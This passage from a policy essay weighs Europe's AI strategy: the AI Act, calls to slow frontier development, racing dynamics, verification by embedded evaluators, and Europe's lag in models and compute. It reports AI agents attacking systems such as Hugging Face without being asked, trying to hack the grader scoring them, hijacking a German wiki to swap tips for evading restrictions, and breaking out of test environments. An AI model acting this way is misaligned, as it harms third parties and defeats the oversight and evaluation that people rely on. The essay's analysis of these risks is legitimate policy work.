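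The AI Act could do the same, because a French start-up usually has to meet the rules with its first customer, while an American one can grow at home for years before hiring compliance lawyers. Moving to California doesn't help a company that wants European customers, since the Act treats developers in Paris and San Francisco alike. Legal uncertainty makes the French start-up's disadvantage worse. In the Lausitzer Rundschau's *„Das größte Problem ist die Rechtsunsicherheit“*, Janis Hecker of Bitkom, the German digital industry association, called it the biggest problem with the Act. Bitkom speaks for companies that would like lighter duties, but unclear rules are a burden whether or not strict ones are justified. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years.

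Defenders of the Act reply that its heaviest duties on models fall on companies that can afford them. That argument was more convincing when the EU set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. In another of the Commission's examples, also cited by PPC Land, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to perform 6.5 × 10²³ operations. At that rate, reaching the threshold takes about 5.7 million chip-hours, or some 11 million euros at two euros an hour. A European company could spend that much and still be far from the frontier. The Commission can raise the threshold, which would probably help European developers more than another delay to the rules on exams and loans.

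The defenders have a stronger case when they point to companies that build on other people's models. Europe has far more of these than developers of large models, and they need to know what a model can do before they put it into a medical device or a payroll program. A small firm in Stuttgart could hardly make a large American developer hand over that information, but the European Commission can, and its guidelines give this as the reason for the documentation duty. A single European law also saves such a firm from dealing with 27 national ones. Civil society groups, more than a hundred of which opposed the digital omnibus in November 2025, believe the law is meant to protect people, so they consider the number of developers it attracts a poor measure of its success.

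Jarzombek himself doesn't put all the blame on the AI Act. He also called for more private investment in data centres and described the EU's own programme for building them as complicated and slow. Repealing the Act would speed up neither the investment nor the programme, but it would remove one of the few means Europe has of making foreign developers test and secure their models.

Europe's market power depends on foreign developers wanting to sell there. If the United States and Asia grow much faster than Europe over the next twenty years, perhaps because their companies use AI better, a foreign developer would lose less by skipping Europe. So even people who would leave building frontier models to others have a reason to want Europeans to use AI well.

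## The case for slowing AI down

European law gives the EU influence over what foreign companies sell in Europe, but little over how fast they develop it. The AI Act doesn't limit the pace of development, and it mostly doesn't cover a model that a company keeps inside its own laboratory. That is a serious gap if the main danger is that developers make AI more powerful faster than anyone learns to control it. People who believe this want companies and governments to slow AI development down. They can share Steinmeier's worries about AI and still think that his remedy, a stronger Europe in the same race, would make things worse.

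### What Amodei asked for

Their cause gained an unusual supporter on 12 September 2026 in Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models and one of the leaders of the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he explicitly did not ask them to stop training models. By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He expects progress to seem fast even then.

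Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI down. The first was that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly, he wrote, because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident at OpenAI involving a swarm of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

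Staying out of the AI race doesn't protect Europeans from such incidents. In an earlier one, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to swap tips for evading restrictions, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

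1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives a team of outsiders permanent access, much like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals.
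3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies. Nolan mentions a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as a possible start.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once and gave the evaluators the right to publish their findings without its editorial control.

People who want to slow AI down have to explain what the extra time is for. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could learn little from them about dangerous systems. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes one or two more years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a decent answer if companies spend the time on safety research. They could also spend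 it on cutting costs and winning customers, which is one reason to want evaluators inside the companies.

The idea was older than his essay. On 4 June Anthropic had said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Company co-founder Jack Clark, one of the two people who wrote that statement, compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Employees of frontier companies shared the worry, and by 28 July 1,134 of them had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 267 anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

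In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He again rejected stopping or pausing AI development. He thinks a pause is infeasible, and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are great.

Some critics distrust Anthropic's calls to slow AI down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. In June the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, had suggested that the company with the best model could show its sincerity by agreeing not to use it for work on frontier AI, while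 everyone else could. The frontier would then stop advancing and the leader would not pull further ahead. Howard complained that Anthropic chose the opposite, though he himself doesn't want AI research to slow down. Both objections are good reasons for governments to set the pace instead of the leading company, but they don't show that the present pace is safe.

### Hagendorff and Simon

The German debate began within two days. Thilo Hagendorff, an AI researcher at the University of Stuttgart, thinks it is right to slow AI development and study the safety risks. In the Deutschlandfunk interview *Ohne internationale Regulierung wird es superintelligente Maschinen geben, glaubt ein KI-Forscher* (2026), he predicted that without international regulation there will be superintelligent machines, usually defined as machines far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

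Hagendorff's prediction resembles the first premise of the case for catching up, that others will go on developing AI whatever Europe does. But he makes it conditional on a lack of international rules, so it gives Europe a reason to work for those rules. It also means Europe would achieve little by slowing down alone.

Judith Simon, an ethicist at the University of Hamburg, thinks slowing down isn't enough. On 16 September she said that developers must first make the systems safer, and accused them of negligence for connecting such powerful systems to the internet. According to Deutschlandfunk's *KI-Entwicklung verlangsamen reicht nicht, man muss sie zuerst sicherer machen* (2026), she also believes that rules cannot control these systems. If she means laws, her view counts against relying on the AI Act. If she means instructions that developers give to a model, she is making a technical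 claim, and the agents that evaded their restrictions on the German wiki are evidence for it.

The difference between them affects what a government should demand. A slower schedule still lets a company release an unsafe model, only later. Simon wants safety first, however long that takes, so a company would have to show that a system is safe before it gets access to the internet. Regulators already treat new medicines roughly this way. Simon's standard is stricter than Amodei's and could amount to a long pause if nobody knows how to meet it.

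### What von der Leyen promised

On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up Amodei's phrase in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. In *State of the Union 2026* (European Commission, 2026), she said she would bring the main frontier companies together to discuss how Europe can support the industry's efforts to pace the frontier. She also said she would continue to work with partners, including Canada and the United Kingdom, on model evaluation, verification and early warning.

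Von der Leyen made only a vague promise to hold a meeting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, noted that von der Leyen gave no date and named no companies, although the Commission already has enforcement powers over their models. Von der Leyen based her case on the companies' warnings, saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". But company leaders disagreed. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

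Members of the European Parliament reacted in different ways, with sceptics pointing out that most leading developers are based outside Europe (Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026)). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed how directly von der Leyen spoke about the dangers. But he still wants Brussels to draw clear red lines, have outsiders test the strongest models, and produce a convincing plan for what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system was still under human control (Soares and Jahangir's *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (2026)). His last point is the most damaging, because the Commission can keep a model off the European market but can't stop a company in California from training the next one.

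Others doubted that the Commission was serious. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the tech industry to loosen digital rules, as Soares and Jahangir also report. Rudl (2026), in *Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz*, stressed that von der Leyen wants AI to spread throughout society. This is compatible with slower frontier development, since hospitals and factories have plenty of existing models to use, but wider use also makes Europe a better customer of the companies she wants to slow down.

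Von der Leyen also disagrees with the German politicians who want Europe to lead. She said "we do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. But she was talking about economic value, while Steinmeier's concern was having a say over the rules.

### How contenders speed each other up

The case against joining the race rests on how each contender reacts to the others:

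1. Developers expect the first company or country with a much stronger system to gain a large and perhaps lasting advantage.
2. Careful testing takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead.
3. Each developer therefore tests less than it would if it had no rivals, even if it thinks that everyone should go more slowly.
4. The rivals see it speeding up and do the same.
5. An agreement to slow down works only if it includes every developer who could overtake the ones that keep it.

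Conclusion: one more serious contender makes such an agreement harder to reach and to keep.

The reasoning is clearer as a game in which two developers, A and B, each choose to go slow or fast. For each outcome, the first number shows how good it is for A and the second how good it is for B.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

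A does better by going fast whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B goes slow, 1 instead of 0 if B goes fast). The same is true of B, so both go fast and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get by going slow. Promising to go slow doesn't change this unless there is a penalty for breaking the promise.

But suppose winning with an unsafe system is dangerous for the winner too, so that going fast alone is worth only 2. Then A prefers to go slow as long as B does. If p is the chance that B goes slow, A can expect 3p from going slow and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from going fast, so going slow is better when p is more than one half. A now needs reassurance that B will go slow more than it needs the threat of punishment. Developers who publicly ask everyone to slow down are acting as if they are in this second game, while Zuckerberg's position implies there is no such problem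 to solve.

With more rivals, A has to trust all of them. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of keeping an agreement, and a single cheat spoils it. With three rivals, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.8³, or 51 percent, so A still goes slow. A fourth rival reduces the chance to 41 percent, and A speeds up. If inspections then raise each rival's reliability to 90 percent, the chance rises to 66 percent and A goes slow again. These numbers are invented, and real developers watch and copy one another, so their choices aren't independent. Still, the example shows how the arrival of a European contender could make an agreement collapse, and how good inspections could offset that effect.

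### The digital ministry's answer

On Monday, 14 September, a spokesperson for the German digital ministry responded to Amodei's call by saying that the ministry did not consider halting development a viable option for Europe, and that strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty required development (B.T.'s *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026)). 凤凰网's *德国数字部：停止AI发展对欧洲不可行* (2026), a Chinese report that also draws on Reuters, adds that the ministry takes the developers' warnings seriously and sees an entirely new kind of threat in AI systems that can break out of test environments and enter other systems. The ministry thinks effective regulation needs both the United States and China, and the German government is pursuing the matter in the G7, a group of seven large democracies.

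Amodei proposed that developers at the frontier improve their models more slowly, which is not what the ministry rejected. Under his proposal, a German company could still use AI and a European developer could still improve a weaker model. The slowdown might even help Europe catch up, depending on how governments write the limits. A cap on the most capable models would leave European developers room to improve, while a cap on everyone's rate of improvement would keep Europe behind. Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead, so the German government has reason to read any such limits carefully.

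The ministry is right that sovereignty requires some AI development. But a model somewhat behind the frontier would be enough for most purposes, and Europe could build one while pressing others to slow down.

Like Hagendorff, the ministry thinks that national or European rules are not enough. But the G7 is an odd choice of forum, because China is not a member and the US president rejected regulation that same day, as Deutschlandfunk reported. At best, the G7 could achieve Amodei's second step, coordination among democracies.

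### Whether a European contender would add to the race

A weak European contender would do little harm. Developers hurry because rivals might overtake them, and a company two years behind the leaders is not such a rival. For the same reason, its government would have little to offer in return for a place in negotiations. If the company came close to the leaders, they would have to include Europe in an agreement, but they would also have one more competitor to fear. The German government aims for third place, which could mean either situation, depending on how far behind second place it is.

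Anthropic is a precedent for joining the AI race in order to restrain it. The company set out to build AI carefully and to make competitors copy its safety practices, much as Steinmeier hopes that a strong Europe could help to shape the rules. In defending this record, Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in it. He writes that this works better for the leader but also works to some extent for others, which is mildly encouraging for Europe, since it is in third place.

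But he also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". After six years of this strategy, he is asking for a slowdown because the race has become too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September, complaining that neither company was acting responsibly. Things might have been worse without Anthropic, and nobody can test that, but the example gives little support to the idea that a company can restrain a race by joining it.

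Unlike a company, a government can bind the AI developers in its jurisdiction by law. The EU could require a European frontier company to admit inspectors and to stop when other developers stop, and could offer this in negotiations. But Europe would already have spent tens of billions of euros building that company. France and Germany opposed binding rules for foundation models in 2023 to protect two much smaller companies, so they would probably fight harder to protect a bigger one.

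Much depends on whether an agreement to slow down is possible. If the United States and China will race whatever happens, a European company would add only a little to a pace that is already dangerous, and Europe would lose little by building one. If there is a fair chance of an agreement, Europe would risk spoiling it to gain a seat at the table that it might not get. People who want to slow AI down should therefore be able to say what an agreement would look like and how to verify that the parties were keeping it.

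### What inspectors would have to check

Governments could start by limiting compute, since chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. But inspectors can't tell from outside what the chips are doing. At the rate in one of the Commission's examples, reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations takes about 5.7 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 such chips could do that in 57 hours, with ordinary work for customers before and after. Scientific American notes that the scale of the infrastructure makes a slowdown harder to monitor and enforce. Inspectors would need reliable records of what the machines had run, and probably a way to check those records without revealing trade secrets or customers' data.

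A limit on compute would also miss improvements that come from better methods. If AI systems find ways to train a stronger model on the same chips, the developer can stay within the limit and still speed up. This kind of progress worries Amodei most. To detect it, someone has to see how much of the research the AI is doing, which is why he calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By November such evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

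Bank supervisors, though, have legal powers, and a bank can't refuse them entry. Evaluators whom a company invites depend on its goodwill, at least until a law requires their presence, and they see only the companies that let them in. An agreement with China would need inspectors whom both governments trust, in both countries' laboratories, including military ones if those train frontier models. Neither government is likely to accept that soon. A ban on AI for biological weapons would be easier to sign, but without inspections a country could secretly break it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing it.

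Governments can begin with smaller steps. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would include independent checks. The slow pace of such diplomacy is a problem. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Arms control treaties have often taken years to negotiate, and Amodei expects much more dangerous swarms within a year.

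Europe could train inspectors and develop ways to check what a data centre has been running without building a frontier model. That would cost far less and would not scare anyone into speeding up. But Nicole Lemke of interface, a think tank, warned after von der Leyen's speech that expertise at the frontier compounds, including the ability to evaluate AI systems. People who have never trained a large model may not know where a developer would hide something. Europe would probably have to hire people with that experience, at salaries that public institutes rarely pay.

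## How far behind Europe is and what closing the gap would take

A European company would change the AI race, or earn Europe a place in negotiations, only if it came close to the leaders. Europe's best model is at least six months behind the American frontier. Europe is much further behind in computing capacity and money, and it would have to grow faster than the leaders to gain on them.

### The best European model

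The strongest model from a European company is Mistral Large 4. Mistral, which is based in Paris, launched a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights at the end of that month. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres.

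At the launch, Mistral said that Large 4 significantly outperformed any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe. Maier (2026) points out in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that this comparison leaves out the strongest open models, which are Chinese. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, combines the results of nine tests, including programming, office work and hard physics problems, into an Intelligence Index. According to its page *Mistral*, Large 4 scored 26 in early December, and Mistral's next best model family scored 5. So Mistral has improved a great deal, though from a low level.

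These scores are no use for measuring progress over time, because Artificial Analysis keeps making the tests harder. The preview of Large 4 got 38 points in October (商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026)) and gets 25 on the current version. To put old and new models on one scale, the company also publishes a Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate. Exam boards use the same method to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ passes a task of difficulty b with probability

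1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes that task half the time. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistician can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) converted these scores into time lags. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to 3 December 2026.

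| Model | Country | Progress Index | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | United States | 368 | leader |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | China | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (open-weight) | United States | 323 | 177 days |

Raschka gives no figure for Mistral, but other rankings let us estimate its minimum lag. In October, Large 4 trailed open models from four Chinese companies, including Moonshot (Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Moonshot's flagship was then Kimi K3, announced on 16 July. K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index that month, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol (scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Claude Fable 5 came out 177 days before Raschka's cut-off date. Large 4 is therefore at least six months behind the American frontier and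 probably at least four and a half months behind the Chinese one. The true lags are longer, since several other models scored between Large 4 and these two.

Public tests may also understate the gap, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

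Mistral does best in cybersecurity. It reports that Large 4 solved 82 percent of a test that requires reproducing a real software vulnerability and then repairing it, more than any other model. But Maier explains that several leading closed models score near zero on this test because they refuse to do it. A company that needs help with this work may reasonably prefer a model that doesn't refuse, but the score is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

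### Compute, money, electricity and people

Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, gave the most quoted comparison at a conference in June 2026, saying that Europe has 5 percent of the world's compute but 20 percent of its economic output. An advertising supplement by FAZ Konferenzen published her interview in July without a source for either number. The EU produces roughly 17 or 18 percent of world output at market exchange rates, and adding Britain and Switzerland raises the share above 20 percent.

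The 5 percent figure is much less certain. Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so researchers estimate the total from press releases, chip sales and satellite images. They also have to decide whether a Microsoft data centre near Frankfurt counts as European. Europe's share is larger when counted by location than by owner, but ownership matters more for independence.

Electricity use gives a rough cross-check. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for 45 percent of the world's data-centre electricity use in 2024, China for 25 percent and Europe for 15 percent. The agency modelled these shares mainly from the number and type of machines in use. If both estimates are about right, Europe has plenty of data centres, but most of them store files and run websites rather than train AI.

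European companies also pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to a 2024 report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. This matters less for AI than the ratio suggests. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts all year, including its cooling and other equipment, uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours. That costs nearly 2,000 euros at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and about 900 at 7 cents, a difference of around 1,000 euros a year for a chip that costs tens of thousands. Waiting for a grid connection is the bigger problem. In 2025 the energy think tank Ember put the average wait in Europe's main data-centre hubs, including Frankfurt, at seven to ten years, long enough for several generations of chips to become obsolete.

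The gap is widest in private investment. Stanford University's AI Index, which adds up funding rounds for AI companies, counted 109 billion dollars in the United States in 2024, 9 billion in China and about 2 billion in Germany. These figures leave out what large companies spend from their own profits, and including that spending would widen the American lead. Amazon alone planned about 200 billion dollars of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI data centres.

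Mistral raised 3 billion euros in September 2026 at a valuation of more than 21 billion euros, according to 商傳媒, a Taiwanese business outlet. FAZ Konferenzen put OpenAI's valuation at over 850 billion dollars in July and Anthropic's at nearly a trillion. Valuations determine how much a company can raise, though they don't measure what it spends. By selling new shares worth 5 percent of its value, Mistral would get about 1 billion euros and Anthropic almost 50 billion dollars.

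Europe has a better supply of researchers than of money, but it has trouble keeping them. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 42 percent of the top fifth worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. The remaining 30 percent worked in Europe and the rest of the world. Many people who build Google's models work in London, so Europeans can have the skills to build a model that no European company owns.

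China has long published the most AI papers overall, but the United States clearly leads in language processing, the field behind chatbots, according to *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* (Weber, Dachs and colleagues, 2026). They wrote the study for Germany's official commission on research and innovation, which had already found in 2024 that Germany and the EU were outside the leading group and might fall further behind.

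### What a fair share of compute would take

Schnitzer's figures imply that Europe would need four times its present share for its compute to match its economy. That takes more than four times the machines, because European machines also add to the world total. Call the world's present compute 100 units, of which Europe has 5 and everyone else 95. If the others stood still, Europe would need E units, where

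E / (E + 95) = 0.20, so E = 23.75

This is 4.75 times what Europe has now. But the others won't stand still. If they quadruple their compute to 380 units, then

E / (E + 380) = 0.20, so E = 95

If the rest of the world quadrupled its compute, Europe would need 19 times its present compute to reach a 20 percent share. Over three years, Europe would have to grow by 167 percent a year while the others grew by 59 percent. A 10 percent share would still require 8.4 times as much compute as today. Even if Europe also quadrupled its compute, its share would stay at 5 percent.

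Comparing Europe's share of compute with its share of output is most useful as a warning about demand. If European companies come to use AI as much as American ones, they will need far more compute than Europe has, and they will rent it from abroad if nobody builds it there. There is no strong reason why the two shares should be equal, and countries don't own steelworks in proportion to their economies either.

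Training one strong model takes much less computing power, as long as it is all in one place. Running Mistral's 4,000 chips for 60 days gives about 5.8 million chip-hours. Older Nvidia H100s would need about that many to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and Mistral's chips are at least twice as fast. Large 4 is therefore probably somewhat above the threshold, where most estimates also put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. At three euros per chip-hour, the run would have cost about 17 million euros. A company with 3 billion euros can afford that many times over. It spends far more on researchers, failed experiments, and the computers that run its models for customers.

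### Announced money and running machines

Much of the compute that European governments have announced does not exist yet. The main programme is the EU's AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Von der Leyen announced them in February 2025 as part of a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI.

| Project | Announced sum | State |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories (four or five) | €20 billion | none running |
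| Schwarz Group data centre, Lübbenau | €11 billion | under construction, first phase due in 2027 |
| Apply AI strategy | about €1 billion | money from existing EU programmes |
| Deutsche Telekom's AI cloud, Munich | €1 billion | running since early 2026, about 10,000 chips |
| JUPITER supercomputer, Jülich | €500 million | running since September 2025, about 24,000 chips |

The 20 billion euros for the gigafactories works out at 40,000 to 50,000 euros per chip, including buildings, which is realistic. Under the Commission's proposal, the EU would pay up to 17 percent of the capital costs, member states would pay at least as much as the EU, and private investors would cover the rest. The investors will want customers before they commit, and many potential customers already rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A year and a half after the announcement, the German state secretary Jarzombek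 called the programme complicated and slow.

Even if the EU builds all the gigafactories, they would have 400,000 to 500,000 chips in total. Oracle planned more than 450,000 for a single site it is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas.

The Commission's *Strategie „KI anwenden“* (Apply AI strategy, October 2025) aims instead to get AI into hospitals, factories, robots and armies, using about 1 billion euros from existing research and digital programmes. According to the Eurostat survey it cites, only 13.5 percent of EU companies used AI. A year later, the figure had risen to about 20 percent. The Commission also promises to help develop frontier models for manufacturing, with trusted third parties pooling data from industrial companies. This could be valuable, because no American developer has that data. But a billion euros spread over so many sectors will not pay for much in any one of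 them.

German plans also mix firm commitments with less definite ones. At the conference where Schnitzer spoke, Wildberger named one firm commitment, a government cloud contract that the federal government had awarded to two German-led European consortia. He said the government was also supporting consortia working on frontier models and building data centres with private investors, but gave no sums. He praised Aleph Alpha's merger with the Canadian company Cohere as a step towards a leading language-model company with a strong base in Germany.

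JUPITER, the largest of the machines already running, has about six times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4, though they are an older type. Europe could therefore train a similar model on public hardware today. But JUPITER also serves hundreds of other groups, including climate researchers and physicists, and a company that wants to stay near the frontier needs a large machine to itself all year.

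### Why catching up might be possible

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a company could match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the original compute. Better chips reduce the cost further. However, the leading developers use the same methods to build stronger models, so falling costs help Europe match older models but not catch up with the newest ones.

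European developers could also download an open-weight model and train it further on their own data, skipping the most expensive stage of development. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the closed frontier on average since January 2026. Starting from one of them would improve on Mistral's position and cost little.

But a company that builds on Kimi can hardly plan to overtake Kimi's makers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which is generally enthusiastic about open models, examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the full recipe for the training data. European developers could adapt such a model but not rebuild it, and they would get no newer versions if the Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. They would also have to check it for slanted answers or hidden weaknesses, which is hard to do from the weights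 alone. A Swiss public consortium took the slower approach of training its own model on public supercomputers, and it released the weights, data and code. The model is far behind the frontier, but the consortium knows how to build a successor.

China is the most encouraging precedent. American export controls have kept the best chips from Chinese developers for years, yet the best Chinese open-weight model was only three months behind in December. The gap would be much larger if money and chips decided everything.

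Europe can't simply repeat this, though. China has considerably more compute than Europe, even if its chips are worse. It also has several strong developers who learn from one another, while Europe has one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their models in mainland China, so Chinese developers have had an enormous home market free of their strongest competitors. Mistral has to win customers in Paris and Munich against the best models in the world. It does have one argument that those competitors lack. It is courting businesses that fear losing access to closed AI, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

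### Why the gap might widen

To catch up, Europe has to improve its models faster than the leaders improve theirs. Suppose its best model is six months behind and its developers make 15 months' worth of frontier progress each year. They gain three months a year and catch up after two years. If they make 12 months' worth, they stay six months behind. If they make 9 months' worth, they are a year behind after two years, even though their models have improved a lot.

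The best AI models are improving quickly. They have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning (Epoch AI). The pace may be higher in 2026. Epoch AI puts this year's average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, or four months, which would imply a gain of 24 points a year if progress were smooth. This is only weak evidence, because scores jump with each release.

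Kreft (2026) argues in *Europas Zukunft im Zeitalter der Künstlichen Intelligenz* that a lead in AI reinforces itself. A company with the best chips develops better models, which attract more users, data and investment, and these pay for more chips. He concludes that anyone who falls behind now will hardly be able to catch up later. Moonshot's success shows that this is too strong as a general rule. But the loop does hold for money, and Mistral's valuation suggests that investors believe in it.

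The leaders' use of AI in their own research, one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slowdown, could greatly strengthen the feedback loop. Schnitzer said that this is why it is so risky for Europe not to keep up. European researchers can use AI too, but they get a model only when its developer releases it. The developer's own staff may have been using it for months, with more compute. American companies also restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. If AI research comes to depend mainly on how many strong AI systems a company can run at once, Europe's small share of compute will hold back both its research and its training of new models.

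### Three possible targets

#### Matching the frontier

Schnitzer said that Europe cannot currently develop frontier models and that catching up will take a good while, if it happens at all. For now, she considers it most important to secure access to the best foreign models by contract. Wildberger may be right that Europe can catch up, because a new method might need much less compute or the leaders might agree to slow down. Otherwise, Europe is very unlikely to catch up within the eighteen months that the German government's task force considers decisive. A single data centre on the scale of Abilene would cost about 22 billion euros at the gigafactories' price per chip, which is more than the EU's whole gigafactory budget and slightly more than Mistral is worth. The owner would have to replace most of the chips after about five years.

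#### Staying a fixed time behind

A European developer that stayed, say, nine months behind the frontier would always have a model about as good as the frontier model of nine months earlier. Mistral may be fairly close to this. A gigafactory would have 25 times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers were increasing the compute in frontier training runs four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a gigafactory used by a single developer could keep pace for about two years before it needed expanding. It would initially cost about 5 billion euros. Europe can afford this, but it would be politically awkward because every large member state would like its own gigafactory, and countries other than France would object to paying for a French company's.

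If progress speeds up, though, the same lag in time becomes a larger gap in ability. A model nine months behind trails by about 10 points if the frontier gains 14 points a year, and by 21 if it gains 28. A European model that is only outdated today could then be useless for some tasks, such as defending networks against attackers who have newer models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models are already six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which is longer than their average lag.

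By one measure, Europe has already met the German government's goal of being number three in AI. In October, Downing reported that independent tests ranked Large 4 the best AI model from outside the United States and China. A target for how many months Europe is behind the leading models would be more demanding and easier to check.

#### Leading in industrial applications

Kreft thinks Europe should build on its own strengths and doesn't need to come first in the AI race or develop every technology itself. Those strengths are mostly in machinery, cars, chemicals and medical technology. The Apply AI strategy describes Europe as ahead in robotics, with more than 90,000 industrial robots installed in 2023 and over 400 makers of service robots. But Chinese factories installed about 276,000 industrial robots that year, three times as many.

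German robot makers disagree about their chances. Sven Parusel of the Munich company Agile Robots told the June conference that Europe could no longer catch up in the purely digital world, but he didn't think it was so far behind in combining fine mechanics with software. Christoph Schell, the head of the robot maker Kuka, was gloomier about German competitiveness. "We are not even close," he said, adding that Germany had about twelve months before the opportunity starts to shrink.

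Schell gave the example of a humanlike arm and hand, which have 27 joints up to the shoulder, while Kuka's best-selling robot has seven. Suppliers of such small joints are emerging in China, where the parts are far cheaper than in Japan or Korea, even though building them should suit Germany's mechanical engineers. Robots also need training data that nobody has collected yet. Parusel estimated that they have 100,000 times less than language models, which learned from text that people had already written. German factories could produce a lot of this data if companies agreed to share it.

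Leading in industrial AI is still the most realistic of the three targets. The leaders' advantage in chips matters less here, European companies already have the customers, and investors recently put 1.4 billion dollars into the German robot maker Neura. But Europe can lose industrial leadership through a single sale, as with Kuka, which has belonged to the Chinese appliance maker Midea since 2017.

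## Whether strong AI gives a government a say over the rules

For now, Europe could afford to stay some months behind the frontier but not to match it. Whether even that is worth the money depends, for Steinmeier, on the say over regulation it would bring. A say can mean influence over three things:

1. Rules inside Europe, meaning what a developer must do to sell there.
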